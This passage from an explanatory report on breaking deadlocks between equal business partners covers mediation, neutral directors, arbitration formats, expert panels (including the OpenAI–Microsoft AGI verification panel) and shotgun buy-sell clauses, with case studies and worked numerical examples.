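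Casella and colleagues report better results from a 2019 experiment by Blume and colleagues, in which only one side had private information. Mediation increased honesty and moderately raised earnings. The evidence therefore supports using confidential meetings to learn what the parties really think, but offers less support for having a mediator try to settle disputes through carefully randomized proposals.

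### How often mediated disputes settle

CEDR (2025), a British dispute resolution center, surveyed 461 UK mediators about civil and commercial cases. The mediators reported that 70% of disputes settled on the day of the mediation and another 17% shortly afterwards, for a total of 87%, compared with 92% in the 2022 survey. CEDR estimates that there were about 21,000 mediations in the year to September 2024, 24% more than in 2022.

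These figures don't mean that mediation would settle 87% of deadlocks. The mediators reported their own results, and those with poor results may have been less likely to reply. Many parties choose mediation because they already want to settle, and some would have settled without it. If 70% of these disputes would have settled anyway, mediation added only 17 percentage points. The survey has no comparison group, so it can't show how many would have. It also covers mostly legal disputes, where the parties can often compromise on an amount of money, whereas owners who disagree about whether to sell a factory may have no middle option.

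Some mediators told CEDR that settlement was harder when the people with authority to decide weren't there. This is a good reason to schedule mediation for after the chief executives have taken over a dispute, or at least to require them to attend.

### When delay does harm

Mediation needn't take long. CEDR's mediators spent an average of about 15 hours on a case, including seven on the day of the mediation. Experienced mediators charged an average of £4,044 for a one-day mediation. Critics object that escalation and mediation only postpone the real decision, but the delay comes mostly from long time limits and from parties who use the talks to stall. Ashurst's *Quickguide Commercial Mediation* advises against mediation when the other side clearly has no intention of settling and only wants to gain time.

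A partner has a reason to stall if it prefers the arrangement that applies during the talks. In the budget example, compared with A's plan, last year's budget is worth €3 million a year less to A and €1 million a year more to B. If those amounts build up evenly over the year, the 104-day ladder costs A about €855,000 and earns B about €285,000. B can therefore attend every meeting and negotiate politely while preferring that the talks end without agreement.

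Delay does little harm when both sides can live with the current arrangement and a decision, such as whether to open an office next year, will be just as useful later. The harm is serious if an opportunity or legal right will expire, or if the business is losing money or staff. For example, a 14-day first step would outlast a supplier's offer that is open for ten days.

Contracts can allow for this by giving urgent matters a shorter escalation ladder, or by letting a partner skip steps when a deadline is near. They can also set an interim rule that neither side would want to prolong. Legal deadlines need their own clause. Browne and Graves (2023) report in *Court of Appeal Rules on Enforceability of Mandatory ADR Clauses* that the claimant in *Kajima* went to court one week before a contractual time limit expired, without first following the dispute procedure. Partners can avoid this problem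 by agreeing to suspend such time limits while they are talking.

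## Independent tiebreakers

Escalation and mediation can fail because they leave the decision with the two sides. An independent tiebreaker can settle the matter even if the two sides never agree. This avoids single-party control only if neither side can choose the tiebreaker alone.

### Directors, arbitrators and experts

Three kinds of people do this work, and they differ in how much they decide.

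| Tiebreaker | What they decide | How they learn the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral director | Any tied vote of the board | Attending meetings and reading board papers |
| Arbitrator | The dispute that the parties refer | Evidence and arguments from both sides |
| Expert | One question that the contract defines | Their own investigation |

A neutral director can decide business questions, such as whether to build a plant, and already knows the company when a tie comes up. Ankura found that about 20% of joint venture boards have an independent director, counting some who are only partly independent. Some of these directors have no vote and only facilitate discussion.

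Arbitrators mostly decide legal claims, though parties can also agree by contract to have them settle a commercial disagreement. Their awards are easy to enforce abroad because more than 170 countries have joined the 1958 New York Convention, which requires courts to recognize the awards.

Expert determination, a binding ruling by a specialist on a defined question of fact or valuation, is usually quicker and cheaper than arbitration. The ruling binds the parties only by contract, so the winner may have to sue if the loser ignores it. English courts rarely reopen these rulings. In *Nikko Hotels v MEPC* (1991), a dispute over a hotel's rent, the judge held that a ruling binds the parties even if the expert's answer is wrong, but has no effect if the expert answered the wrong question, so the wording of the question matters as much as the choice of expert.

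### What a friendly neutral is worth

In the budget example from earlier sections, A's plan for a new plant would earn A €5 million and B €3 million, while last year's budget would earn A €2 million and B €4 million. Suppose a neutral director will decide between them and would approve A's plan with probability *p*. If the owners leave it to the director, A can expect 2 + 3*p* and B can expect 4 − *p*, in millions of euros. Agreeing on the plan beforehand earns them €8 million together, which is 2 − 2*p* more. If they split that gain equally, A pays B

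2(1 − *p*)

A neutral tiebreaker who is equally likely to vote either way has the same effect as a coin toss, and A pays €1 million. If A can install someone who would approve the plan four times out of five, the payment falls by €600,000, to €400,000, even though the owners settle and the tiebreaker never votes.

Both sides therefore have good reason to fight over the appointment, and if each can veto the other's candidates, they may deadlock over that too. One solution is for the sides to take turns striking names from a list. With five candidates, A strikes the two who lean most toward B, B strikes the two who lean most toward A, and the one in the middle gets the job. This works only if the list is balanced. If A wrote it and all five lean toward A, the one in the middle does too, so partners often ask an arbitration institution to supply the names or to make the appointment if they can't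 agree.

A neutral whom one side can dismiss or decline to reappoint has a reason to please that side. If reappointment needs both sides' consent, the neutral has a reason to please both, perhaps by giving each some wins regardless of merit. A single long term, or removal only by a court, reduces that pressure but also leaves the partners with a bad choice for longer.

### Germany's eleventh member

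German coal and steel companies have had a neutral board member for 75 years. The *Act on the Co-determination of Employees in the Supervisory and Management Boards* (1951, published in English by the Federal Ministry of Justice and Consumer Protection) covers coal and iron ore mining and steelmaking companies with more than 1,000 employees. The standard supervisory board has five members for the shareholders, five for the employees, and an eleventh who belongs to neither side.

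The eleventh member can't represent a trade union or an employers' association, work for one, or have done either in the year before the election. The member also can't work in the company or have a significant economic interest in it. The same conditions apply to one of the five members on each side. Nobody on the board has to follow instructions.

The shareholders' meeting formally elects the eleventh member, but it can't start with a candidate of its own. The procedure has up to five steps:

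1. The other ten members propose a candidate by a majority of all their votes, including at least three members from each side.
2. If they can't agree, or the shareholders' meeting doesn't elect their candidate, each side picks two members of a conciliation committee. The committee has one month to name three people, and the meeting elects one of them.
3. The meeting can refuse all three only for important reasons, which it must state. The committee can ask the higher regional court to review the refusal. If the court finds it unjustified, the meeting has to elect one of the three.
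4. If the court upholds the refusal, the committee names three more people under the same rules.
5. If the court upholds a second refusal, or if the committee names nobody, the shareholders' meeting chooses alone.

The first step requires a majority of each side, three of five, so neither side can impose a candidate on the other, and one or two holdouts can't block one. Boycotting the committee doesn't help, because two members are enough to proceed if the others stay away without a good excuse, and the boycotting side's opponents can then write the list.

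The last step, however, favors the shareholders. If the committee splits 2–2 over every name and submits no list, the choice passes to the shareholders' meeting. The shareholders' side can therefore hold out, while the employees' side has to find names that the others will accept. A court might not tolerate an obvious attempt to exploit this, but the act contains no express rule against it. Two equal owners who copied the procedure would do better to have a court or an arbitration institution make the final appointment.

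Larger companies may have boards of 15 or 21, where the protection is weaker. On a board of 21, each side has ten members, but the act doesn't expressly raise the minimum of three. As written, it could allow ten members from one side and three from the other to propose a neutral whom the other seven oppose.

Only a court can remove the eleventh member, and only for good cause after at least three board members petition for it. Either side can easily find three members to sign, but it must then persuade a judge. By contrast, the shareholders' meeting can remove the shareholders' members, and employees' members can lose their seats at the request of the works councils, the elected bodies that represent staff.

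The eleventh member also prevents boycotts of the board itself. A quorum is half the members, or six of 11, so each side can meet without the other only if the neutral member attends. Under the 1976 act, by contrast, the shareholders' members can meet alone.

Under the act, the neutral member can break ties on most matters, but the board can't appoint or dismiss the labor director, the executive responsible for staff, if a majority of the employees' members vote against it. This gives a veto to the side that cares most about the post.

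### How neutral members have voted

The neutral member was controversial from the start. Walter Pahl called the seat "hotly contested" in a 1951 trade union journal article, reprinted by German History in Documents and Images. Neutral members seem to vote on very few ties.

Walter Riester held the tiebreaking seat at the Bremen steelworks, now owned by ArcelorMittal, for more than two decades and never had to break a tie, according to *Former EU Parliament Chief Takes Deciding Vote at Stahlwerk Bremen* (2026). Martin Schulz, a former president of the European Parliament, succeeded him in June 2026. *III‑ Coal and Steel*, teaching material from Le Moyne College in the United States, also describes boards that rarely vote and decide nearly everything unanimously.

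This evidence is thin because Riester described a single company, the college gives no figures, and nobody seems to have published a count of neutral members' votes. Few companies still fall under the act. Höpner and Müllenborn (2010), in *Mitbestimmung im Unternehmensvergleich*, found only three among 82 of Germany's largest companies in 2008.

A lack of ties also has several possible explanations. Each side may settle because it can guess how the neutral would vote, as in the budget example. Unions are strong in steel, so managers may have avoided fights with them under any voting rule. The neutral may prefer not to vote. Riester must have gone through several reappointments in more than 20 years, and a neutral who never votes gives neither side a reason to object.

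Riester's career shows that a neutral member can come from one side of the conflict. Before taking the seat, he had been deputy leader of the union IG Metall and then Germany's labor minister. The act allows a former union official to serve a year after leaving the union post. Someone with that background may understand both sides and have the standing to bring them together. The shareholders' members could also have withheld their approval.

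Höpner and Müllenborn count the neutral member as a separate source of influence for employees, because it replaces the chair's casting vote, which favors the shareholders. Employers oppose extending the model for much the same reason. The German employers' federation (BDA) argues in *70 years of co-determination in the coal and steel industry* (2021) that the coal and steel rules arose from exceptional conditions after the Second World War and would weaken international acceptance of the German system. It also says that the 1976 act is constitutional only because the chair has a second vote. But the Constitutional Court's 1979 judgment held only that the owners' final say was enough to protect their property, which leaves open whether a law could give them less.

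Two equal owners don't have this problem, since neither starts with a right to the final say. But they share the employers' worry that an outsider with no money in the business could make a decision that costs them a great deal.

### Why three independent directors didn't save TNK-BP

TNK-BP was a Russian oil company that BP and AAR, a group of Russian billionaire investors, founded in 2003 and owned equally. In 2008 they quarreled over who controlled it. AAR complained that BP treated the venture as a subsidiary and held back its expansion abroad. Robert Dudley, the chief executive BP had nominated, left Russia that summer after visa trouble.

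The owners settled their dispute in September 2008. They agreed that Dudley would leave and that the board would have four directors from each side and three independents. The independents were Gerhard Schröder, a former German chancellor, James Leng, a British industrialist, and Alexander Shokhin, the head of a Russian business lobby. The board had 11 members, as a German steel company's does, but three neutral members instead of one.

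The next big dispute was between the owners over what their contract allowed, and the independent directors had no power to rule on it. In January 2011 BP agreed to swap shares with Rosneft, Russia's state-controlled oil company, and to explore the Arctic with it. AAR objected that the shareholders' agreement required BP to pursue Russian projects through TNK-BP. AAR went to the High Court in London and then to arbitrators, who blocked the deal, and it collapsed in May 2011.

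By early 2012 Schröder and Leng had left, and without them the board couldn't form a quorum. The company's chief executive, Mikhail Fridman of AAR, resigned in May. Rosneft bought out both owners in March 2013 for about $55 billion.

The independents may well have helped with ordinary business between 2009 and 2011, since the company kept growing. But they had authority only over board decisions, and the owners' most serious conflict was not a board matter. Their departure also showed that a neutral seat is useful only while it is filled. A contract can provide for a vacancy by naming a deputy or by letting an outside body fill the seat within a few weeks.

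The aerospace and defense venture in Ankura's review took almost the opposite approach, letting its independent director rule only on the venture's scope. The negotiators had argued over scope while drafting the deal, so they knew it was likely to cause disputes later. BP and AAR fell out over much the same question, and a director with that power could have ruled on it before BP signed with Rosneft.

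A narrow power is also easier to grant, because neither owner risks losing control of the budget or the choice of managers, but it cannot resolve deadlocks outside its scope. Decisions within that scope can still involve a lot of money. For example, a ruling that a €500 million contract falls outside the venture may leave one partner free to take it alone.

### Nexperia and the court's director

At Nexperia, a chipmaker based in the Netherlands, a court gave the deciding vote to a director whom the owner hadn't chosen. The owner was the Chinese company Wingtech, so Nexperia wasn't an equal venture. Wingtech's founder, Zhang Xuezheng, was also Nexperia's chief executive. In October 2025 three other Nexperia executives complained to the Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, which handles company disputes. The court suspended Zhang, appointed Guido Dierick as the director with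 the deciding vote, and put all but one of Nexperia's shares under an administrator's control.

These powers resemble those of a Delaware custodian, but much of Nexperia's business was beyond the court's reach. Before the dispute, a plant in Dongguan, China, handled about 70% of shipments, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*. China restricted exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories within days, and carmakers ran short of chips. The Chinese operation stopped taking orders from the Dutch head office, which then stopped sending it wafers, the silicon discs used to make chips. Yicai Global reports that the Chinese side had rebuilt its supply chain and restarted the plant by September 2026.

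In early November 2026, Nexperia sought $2 billion in damages from Wingtech, Zhang and two of its own Chinese units. It accuses them of building a competing supply chain (Li, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*, 2026). Wingtech rejects the claim and says the court-appointed managers discriminate against Chinese investors, according to *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

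On November 11 the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to withdraw certain claims in Chinese courts or face penalties of up to €300 million. Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026) reports that Wingtech will appeal and says the order has no legal effect in China. The court's appointees now plan to ask investors whether they would buy a majority or minority stake. They deny wanting to break up the company, but Wingtech says they have proposed separating the Chinese business, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). TechNode's *Nexperia interim CEO says chipmaker could still reunite with China operations* (2026) reports that the interim chief executive, Stefan Tilger, still thinks the two halves could reunite.

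A court can appoint a neutral tiebreaker within days, even when the parties would never agree on one, but the losing side then has little reason to regard that person as neutral. Wingtech might have resisted any director who took away its control, but it would have had weaker grounds for objecting to someone it had approved in advance. A deciding vote also has no effect on people who don't accept the board's authority, such as the managers in Dongguan.

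### Conventional and final-offer arbitration

In final-offer arbitration, the arbitrator must choose one side's proposal unchanged, whereas a conventional arbitrator can choose any award, including a compromise. People also call it baseball arbitration because baseball has used it for players' salaries since 1974. Ankura reports that commercial contracts increasingly use it to give both sides an incentive to be reasonable from the start.

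Suppose A and B own the venture, and A sells it a raw material. A wants a high annual price, B wants a low one, and the arbitrator thinks €6 million is fair.

In conventional arbitration, the arbitrator might give equal weight to that figure and to the midpoint between the two offers. If A asks for €8 million and B offers €5 million, the midpoint is €6.5 million and the award is €6.25 million. If A asks for €12 million instead, the midpoint rises to €8.5 million and the award to €7.25 million. Asking for €4 million more gains A €1 million, so both sides have a reason to exaggerate.

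In final-offer arbitration, the arbitrator picks the offer closer to €6 million. B's €5 million therefore wins against A's €8 million, and would win by a wider margin against €12 million. A loses by exaggerating, but would have won by asking for €6.9 million.

Real arbitrators are less naive than those in the first calculation. Farber and Bazerman (1986) found in *The General Basis of Arbitrator Behavior* that when the offers are far apart, arbitrators pay less attention to them and rely more on the facts. This limits what a party can gain from an absurd demand in conventional arbitration.

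Final-offer arbitration also has less effect on the offers than its supporters hope, because the parties don't know exactly what the arbitrator considers fair. Suppose they know only that the figure is equally likely to be anywhere between €4 million and €8 million. If B offers €4 million, A's options look like this:

| A's demand | A's chance of winning | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| €7 million | 62.5% | €5.875 million |
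| €8 million | 50% | €6 million |
| €9 million | 37.5% | €5.875 million |

A does best by asking for €8 million, the top of the range, and B does best by offering €4 million, the bottom. Neither will go beyond the range or move toward the middle. Brams and Merrill made the general point in a 1983 paper subtitled *There Is No Median Convergence*.

This makes final-offer arbitration a bigger gamble than conventional arbitration. With these offers, the price always ends up €2 million from the middle, whereas it would be €1 million away on average if a conventional arbitrator simply awarded the fair figure. People who dislike risk should therefore be keener to settle when the alternative is final-offer arbitration. A might accept €5.5 million to avoid an even chance of €4 million or €8 million, and B might pay €6.5 million, so any price in between would suit both.

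The two methods work the same way when the question has only two answers. If the owners disagree about whether to sell a factory and neither can change the terms, any arbitrator has to choose one side's position. Final-offer arbitration helps when each side can reshape its proposal, for example by adding job guarantees to the sale. But when a proposal covers several subjects, the arbitrator may have to accept a bad clause to get a good one. The owners can avoid this by letting the arbitrator choose separately on each subject, though that brings back some room for compromise.

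### Does an available arbitrator weaken bargaining?

Critics of arbitration worry about a chilling effect, in which the parties hold back concessions because they expect an arbitrator to decide. Ashenfelter, Currie, Farber and Spiegel (1992) tested this in *An Experimental Comparison of Dispute Rates in Alternative Arbitration Systems* by having pairs of people bargain over money under different rules. In rounds without an arbitrator, pairs that failed to agree lost everything. In the other rounds, an arbitration procedure settled any disagreement. The experimenters drew the arbitrator's idea of a fair award from the same distribution under each procedure, so only the rules differed.

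Disputes were much less common when people had no arbitrator. Final-offer arbitration produced at least as many disputes as conventional arbitration, although its supporters expect it to produce fewer. Disputes were rarer when the arbitrator's decision was harder to predict, which fits the idea that people settle to avoid risk.

Having an arbitrator available may also slow learning. Bolton and Katok (1998), in *Reinterpreting Arbitration's Narcotic Effect*, had people bargain repeatedly and found that they were slower to learn to reach agreement when they could fall back on arbitration. Two owners who send their first few disputes to an arbitrator may therefore be worse at settling later ones themselves.

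The size of the effect should depend on what would happen without an arbitrator. In the budget example, suppose an arbitrator would approve A's plan and arbitration would cost each owner €500,000. Failing to agree would then cost them €1 million together. Without an arbitrator, it would cost them €13 million if work stops for lack of a budget, because they would lose €5 million instead of earning €8 million, but only €2 million if last year's budget carries over. Arbitration removes most of the pressure to settle in the first case and only half of it in the second. The experiment resembles the first case, so it probably overstates the effect on partners who have a tolerable default.

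An arbitrator can leave the parties better off even if having one makes them bargain less well and leads to more disputes. If one negotiation in ten failed without an arbitrator and each failure cost €13 million, the average loss would be €1.3 million. Even if every negotiation ended in arbitration, the average loss would be €1 million. The drawback is that an outsider makes more of the parties' decisions.

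Final-offer arbitration needn't lead to constant hearings. In baseball, clubs and players settle most cases before a hearing. But a salary is a single number, and both sides can look up what similar players earn. Partners deciding whether to enter a new market have no such comparison.

### Experts, and the panel that was to verify AGI

Expert determination works best when the question is narrow and specialists would mostly give the same answer. For example, an accountant can value a half share in a company, and a third reader can settle a disagreement between two others about a medical screening scan. On such questions the expert has little discretion, so it matters less who chose them.

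OpenAI and Microsoft tried to use experts for a much harder question, whether OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest outside investor and had rights to its technology and a share of its revenue, and some of these terms depended on the answer. Under the original arrangement, OpenAI's board would decide when OpenAI had achieved AGI, so one party could trigger a change in the contract at the other's expense.

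Under a new agreement that OpenAI and Microsoft announced on October 28, 2025, an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or until 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products would run to 2032 regardless of the panel's decision.

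With the panel in place, OpenAI could no longer settle the question alone, but it still controlled the timing because only its declaration could start the process. OpenAI had more to gain if the panel confirmed the declaration, and Microsoft if the panel rejected it, so each had a reason to want experts who favored its side.

The companies never disclosed who would choose the panel's members, how many there would be, or who could remove them. They also didn't publish the standard the panel would apply, the majority it would need, its deadline or its access to OpenAI's unreleased models. Any of these terms could have decided who held the power. For example, if each company had named two of four members and verification had required three votes, each company would have had a veto and the panel itself could have deadlocked. If OpenAI had controlled what the panel could see, even independent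 members would have depended on OpenAI for their evidence.

The missing standard mattered most. The Information reported in 2024 that an earlier agreement between the companies tied AGI to systems capable of earning about $100 billion in profits. An accountant could come close to checking that threshold. If the panel had to apply OpenAI's general definition instead, it would have had to decide what counts as "most economically valuable work", which experts disagree about widely. Experts' views on AI are often public, so whoever picked the panel could have predicted much of its answer.

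The panel never announced a ruling. In April 2026 the companies amended their agreement again, replacing a question that experts might have argued over for months with fixed dates. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now run through 2030, up to a total cap, regardless of OpenAI's technological progress. Microsoft keeps its license to models and products until 2032, but the license is no longer exclusive.

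## Shotgun buy-sell clauses

Under a shotgun clause, one owner leaves the business and the other can then decide the disputed question alone, whereas an independent tiebreaker settles the question and both owners stay.

### How the clause works

Landeo and Spier (2013), in *Shotguns and Deadlocks*, quote a typical clause from the operating agreement of the Omnibus Financial Group, an American company. Clauses of this kind work in three steps:

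1. One owner sends the other a written notice that states a price, often for 1% of the company.
2. The other owner has a fixed time, usually 30 to 60 days, to choose between selling its own share at that price and buying the first owner's share at the same price.
3. The buyer pays, and the seller hands over its share.

Setting the price per 1% of the company lets owners with unequal shares use the same clause. The contract should specify what happens if the second owner doesn't respond or the buyer doesn't pay.

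Lawyers use the names of these clauses inconsistently. Many call the procedure above a Texas shootout or Russian roulette. The advisory firm Rödl (2026) uses "Texas shoot-out" for a procedure in which the second owner can reply with a higher bid for the first owner's shares, and "Mexican shoot-out" for one in which both owners submit confidential bids. The table compares the main procedures.

| Procedure | Who sets the price | Who buys |
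|---|---|---|
| Shotgun clause | One owner | Whichever owner the other one chooses |
| Counter-bidding | Both owners, in rising bids | The higher bidder |
| Sealed-bid auction | Both owners, in secret bids | The higher bidder |
| One-way option | An appraiser or a formula | The owner the contract names |

A one-way option gives one owner the right to buy the other owner's share (a call option) or to sell its own share to the other owner (a put option). Both know in advance who will buy, so the buyer wants a low price and the seller a high one, and neither can be trusted to set it. They therefore need an appraiser, who may be expensive and may know less about the business than they do. They can also disagree about whom to appoint.

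A buyout clause has to deal with the company's debts as well as its shares. In *Haley v. Talcott*, a 2004 Delaware case, two equal owners of a company that held a restaurant's land had both personally guaranteed the company's $720,000 bank loan. Their contract had an exit clause, but using it wouldn't have released Haley from the guarantee, so the court found the clause inadequate and ordered the company dissolved.

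### Why a single price should be fair

Suppose A and B each own half of a business, and each half is worth €100 million to either of them. If A names a price of €65 million, B will buy A's half for €35 million less than it is worth. If A names €120 million, B will sell, and A will overpay by €20 million. A can be sure of avoiding a loss only by naming €100 million.

Parents use the same method when they have one child cut a cake and the other pick a piece. Frank Easterbrook, an American judge, wrote in 2002 that the possibility of having to buy or sell "keeps the first mover honest".

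A shotgun clause also needs only one willing owner to break a deadlock. Landeo and Spier point out that ordinary negotiations fail if one owner is spiteful enough to accept a loss to hurt the other. With a shotgun clause, the other owner can end the deadlock by naming a fair price, and the spiteful owner can't prevent it.

A spiteful owner can still cause trouble when naming the price. *Decker v. Decker*, a 2006 Wisconsin case, involved two brothers, Frederick and David Decker, who owned a real estate company. Frederick named a price almost three times what David's share was worth. David agreed to sell, and Frederick then refused to pay. The trial court eventually ordered Frederick to sell to David at market value.

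The case for a single fair price depends on three assumptions, each of which can fail: that both owners can pay, that both know what the business is worth, and that it is worth the same to each of them.

### When one owner can't pay

Suppose each half of the venture is worth €100 million, but B can raise only €60 million, and A knows it. A names a price of €65 million. B would rather buy at that price but is €5 million short, so B has to sell and loses €35 million to A.

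A could have named an even lower price, just above €60 million. B can therefore lose up to the difference between what its half is worth and what it can raise. If B could raise €99 million, it could lose no more than about €1 million.

A takes a risk, since B may find the money after all. A gains €35 million if B can't pay and loses €35 million if B can, so a price of €65 million makes sense for A only if B is more likely than not to be unable to pay. A bank that believed B's valuation would lend the missing €5 million. But outsiders find it hard to value a private company, especially within 30 days, and much of its worth may depend on the owners' skills and contacts.

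Contracts can give the buyer more time to raise money or let the buyer pay in installments, so the departing owner in effect lends the money. Landeo and Spier also mention a Canadian firm, the Shotgun Fund, that specializes in financing owners who have received a shotgun offer.

B can also protect itself by acting first. If B names €99 million, A does better by buying a half worth €100 million than by selling its own, and B loses only €1 million. But A may sell anyway, knowing that B can't pay. A contract can reduce that risk by canceling the offer of an owner who fails to pay. Some harsher contracts let the other side buy the defaulting owner's share at a discount.

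Courts give the poorer owner some protection, but not reliably. An owner can argue that a very low offer violates the duties of loyalty and good faith that partners owe each other. But in *D'Angelo v. Leone* (2007), a New York court upheld a clause despite the owners' unequal wealth, because they "did not negotiate terms to protect the less wealthy shareholder". *Trigger Happy or Gun Shy?* (Brooks, Landeo and Spier, 2009) recommends shotgun clauses only for owners with similar financial resources and ability to run the business.

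### When the business is worth more to one owner

A business can be worth more to one owner than to the other, for instance because only one has a factory that uses its products. The price an owner names then depends on what it knows about the other owner.

If the whole business is worth €9 million to A and €6 million to B, and both know this, A can name a price just above €3 million. Buying would leave B with slightly less than €3 million, so B sells, and A ends up with almost €6 million. If B names the price instead, it can ask for just under €4.5 million, and A will buy. Each owner therefore wants to name the price.

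The economist Vincent Crawford analyzed this problem in 1977 as a game of divide and choose. He showed that neither side prefers what the other got, but the result may be neither efficient nor equitable. A is happy with its €6 million and B would not swap places at that price, yet A has taken nearly all the benefit of the break-up. Crawford later proposed auctioning the right to make the offer, so that whoever gets the advantage pays for it.

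The advantage moves to the chooser when the owners don't know each other's valuations. Preston McAfee showed this in 1992. In a simple version of the problem, each owner knows what the whole business is worth to itself, and considers the other's figure equally likely to be anywhere between €0 and €12 million. The owner who names the price has valuation *x*, and the chooser has valuation *y*. At a price *p* for a half share, the chooser buys if *y* − *p* is more than *p*, that is, if *y* is more than 2*p*. In millions of euros, the proposer's average payoff is

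*p*(1 − *p*/6) + (*x* − *p*)(*p*/6)

The first part covers the cases in which the proposer sells, and the second those in which it buys. The price that maximizes this sum is

*p* = *x*/4 + 1.5

An owner who values the business at €9 million expects to be the buyer, so it names €3.75 million for a half share that it values at €4.5 million. If the other owner values the business at €8 million, it will buy at that price, and the business goes to the owner who values it less. Owners with low valuations expect to sell, so they name a price above half of what the business is worth to them.

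### Auctions between partners

A sealed-bid auction can avoid that mistake. In 1987, Peter Cramton, Robert Gibbons and Paul Klemperer studied the conditions under which partners can always transfer a business to whoever values it most, without outside money and without anyone expecting to lose by taking part. They found that partners with equal shares can do this, but a sole owner and an outside buyer generally can't. Equal partners don't know whether they will buy or sell, so neither has a clear reason to overstate or understate the value of the business. With two owners and evenly spread valuations, such a transfer is possible as long as neither owns more than about 79%.

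In one suitable auction, both owners submit a secret bid for a half share, and the higher bidder buys the other's half at the midpoint between the bids. If valuations of the business range from €0 to €12 million, each owner does best by bidding a third of their valuation plus €1 million. An owner who values the business at €9 million bids €4 million, and one who values it at €8 million bids about €3.67 million. The owner with the higher valuation therefore buys the other's half for about €3.83 million.

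The table shows what the two owners get on average over all possible valuations, in millions of euros. Before the break-up, each owner values its half at €3 million on average.

| Procedure | Proposer | Chooser | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shotgun clause | 3.25 | 4.625 | 7.875 |
| Procedure | One bidder | Other bidder | Total |
| Sealed-bid auction | 4 | 4 | 8 |

The shotgun clause wastes only €125,000 on average because it rarely gives the business to an owner who values it much less than the other does. It has a much larger effect on how the owners share the benefit of breaking up. The proposer gains €250,000 on average, while the chooser gains €1.625 million, six and a half times as much. An owner who wants out therefore has a strong reason to wait for the other to propose.

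In 2008, María-Angeles de Frutos and Thomas Kittsteiner suggested a remedy similar to Crawford's. The owners bid to decide who has to name the price, and the bidding compensates the one who does. It also makes the result more efficient, because the bids reveal something about how much each owner values the business.

Shotgun clauses have proved more efficient in the laboratory than theory predicts. Brooks and colleagues cite an experiment by Kittsteiner, Axel Ockenfels and Nadja Trhal in which participants had to use either a shotgun clause or a sealed-bid auction, and both procedures were efficient.

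### Why owners prefer to choose

Bauch and Müller (2026), in *Calling the Price or Making the Call?*, set out conditions under which owners would rather choose whether to buy or sell than name the price. Their model allows for owners who dislike risk, hold unequal shares or have valuations from different ranges. They conclude that the difference between the two roles can deter owners from starting the procedure even when a break-up would benefit both.

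An owner who values the business at €9 million can avoid risk by naming a price of €4.5 million for a half share, because it ends up with €4.5 million in value whether it buys or sells. But its half was already worth that much, so it gains nothing by starting the process. To have any chance of a gain, it has to name a different price and risk a loss.

*The Texas Shoot-Out under Knightian uncertainty* (Bauch and Riedel, 2024) examines owners who can't put reliable odds on each other's valuations and who guard against the worst case. Over a middle range of valuations, such an owner names a price of exactly half its own valuation of the business, and the business goes to whoever values it more. The range grows with the uncertainty, according to an earlier version, *The Texas Shootout under Uncertainty* (2022). With equal shares, both owners still prefer to be the chooser and would rather not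 trigger the clause.

### When one owner knows more

The managing owner of a business often knows its value better than an owner who only supplied money. In an example from Landeo and Spier, the business has a 75% chance of being worth $250 million and a 25% chance of being worth $500 million, and only the managing owner knows which it is.

If the uninformed owner has to name a price, its best choice is $125 million. If the business is worth $250 million, the two owners then split the value equally. If it is worth $500 million, the informed owner buys at that price and comes away with $375 million.

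If the informed owner names the price, it can't exploit its knowledge as easily. Suppose it names half the venture's true value, and the uninformed owner tosses a coin to decide whether to buy or sell. Each owner then gets half the value. The informed owner wouldn't gain on average by naming a false price, because it would lose as much from one result of the toss as it would gain from the other.

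Landeo and Spier therefore want courts to use shotgun sales more often when they break up companies, and to make the better-informed owner name the price. Canadian courts already do this in some cases. In *Kinzie v. Dells* (2010), the judge explained that a court normally has whoever is best placed to assess the value name the price. Owners who sign a contract years earlier can't always predict who that will be.

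The rule also has a weakness, because the better-informed owner is often the one who can run the business better. When both sides know this, the abler owner gains by naming the price, as A did in the example with €9 million and €6 million. Requiring that owner to make the offer prevents them from exploiting their information but lets them profit from their ability. Requiring the other owner to make it does the reverse, so no choice of proposer solves both problems. Landeo and Spier suggest other protections for such cases, such as an extra payment to the seller if the buyer soon resells the company for more.

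A sealed-bid auction doesn't solve the information problem either. The uninformed owner bids cautiously because it is most likely to win when it has bid too much. The informed owner can then buy a valuable business cheaply.

### A clause that owners seldom use

In 2007 the American trade association for real estate investment trusts surveyed its members about shotgun clauses. All 33 respondents had them in their agreements, but 82% said owners rarely or never used them. Brooks and colleagues, who report the survey, also cite two experienced real estate lawyers who had rarely, if ever, seen anyone trigger such a clause.

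The survey covers only members who replied, and such clauses are close to standard in their industry. They are much less common elsewhere, and Ankura found them particularly rare in joint venture agreements. The survey also can't distinguish between owners who had no reason to use the clause, those who negotiated by threatening to use it, and those who wanted to separate but were afraid to make the offer.

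Another explanation, from Brooks and colleagues, is that an owner can often do better with an ordinary offer. Suppose a business is worth nothing while two equal owners stay together and €2 million once one of them leaves. The best shotgun offer gives each owner €1 million. But if one owner can make a single final offer to buy the other's half, it can offer one cent. The other does better to accept, because refusing would keep the two together and leave its half worth nothing. A shotgun offer removes that threat, because the other owner must either buy or sell at the named price.

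In practice people refuse insulting offers, and an owner may not know what the business is worth. The theory predicts that an uninformed owner making the offer will never choose the shotgun clause, but that an informed owner sometimes will. Suppose the business is worth between €0 and €10 million under shared ownership and €1 million more under a single owner. According to the paper's formulas, an informed owner with an equal share makes a shotgun offer if the value under shared ownership is between about €1.4 million and €8.6 million.

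Outside that range, the other owner has less reason to fear a trick. For example, if the business is worth nearly the maximum, a high offer to buy is convincing because the true value can't be much higher. If sole ownership would add €3 million instead of €1 million, the range shrinks to between about €4.2 million and €5.8 million. If the gain exceeds about €3.6 million, the informed owner never uses the clause.

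### The experiment with three kinds of offer

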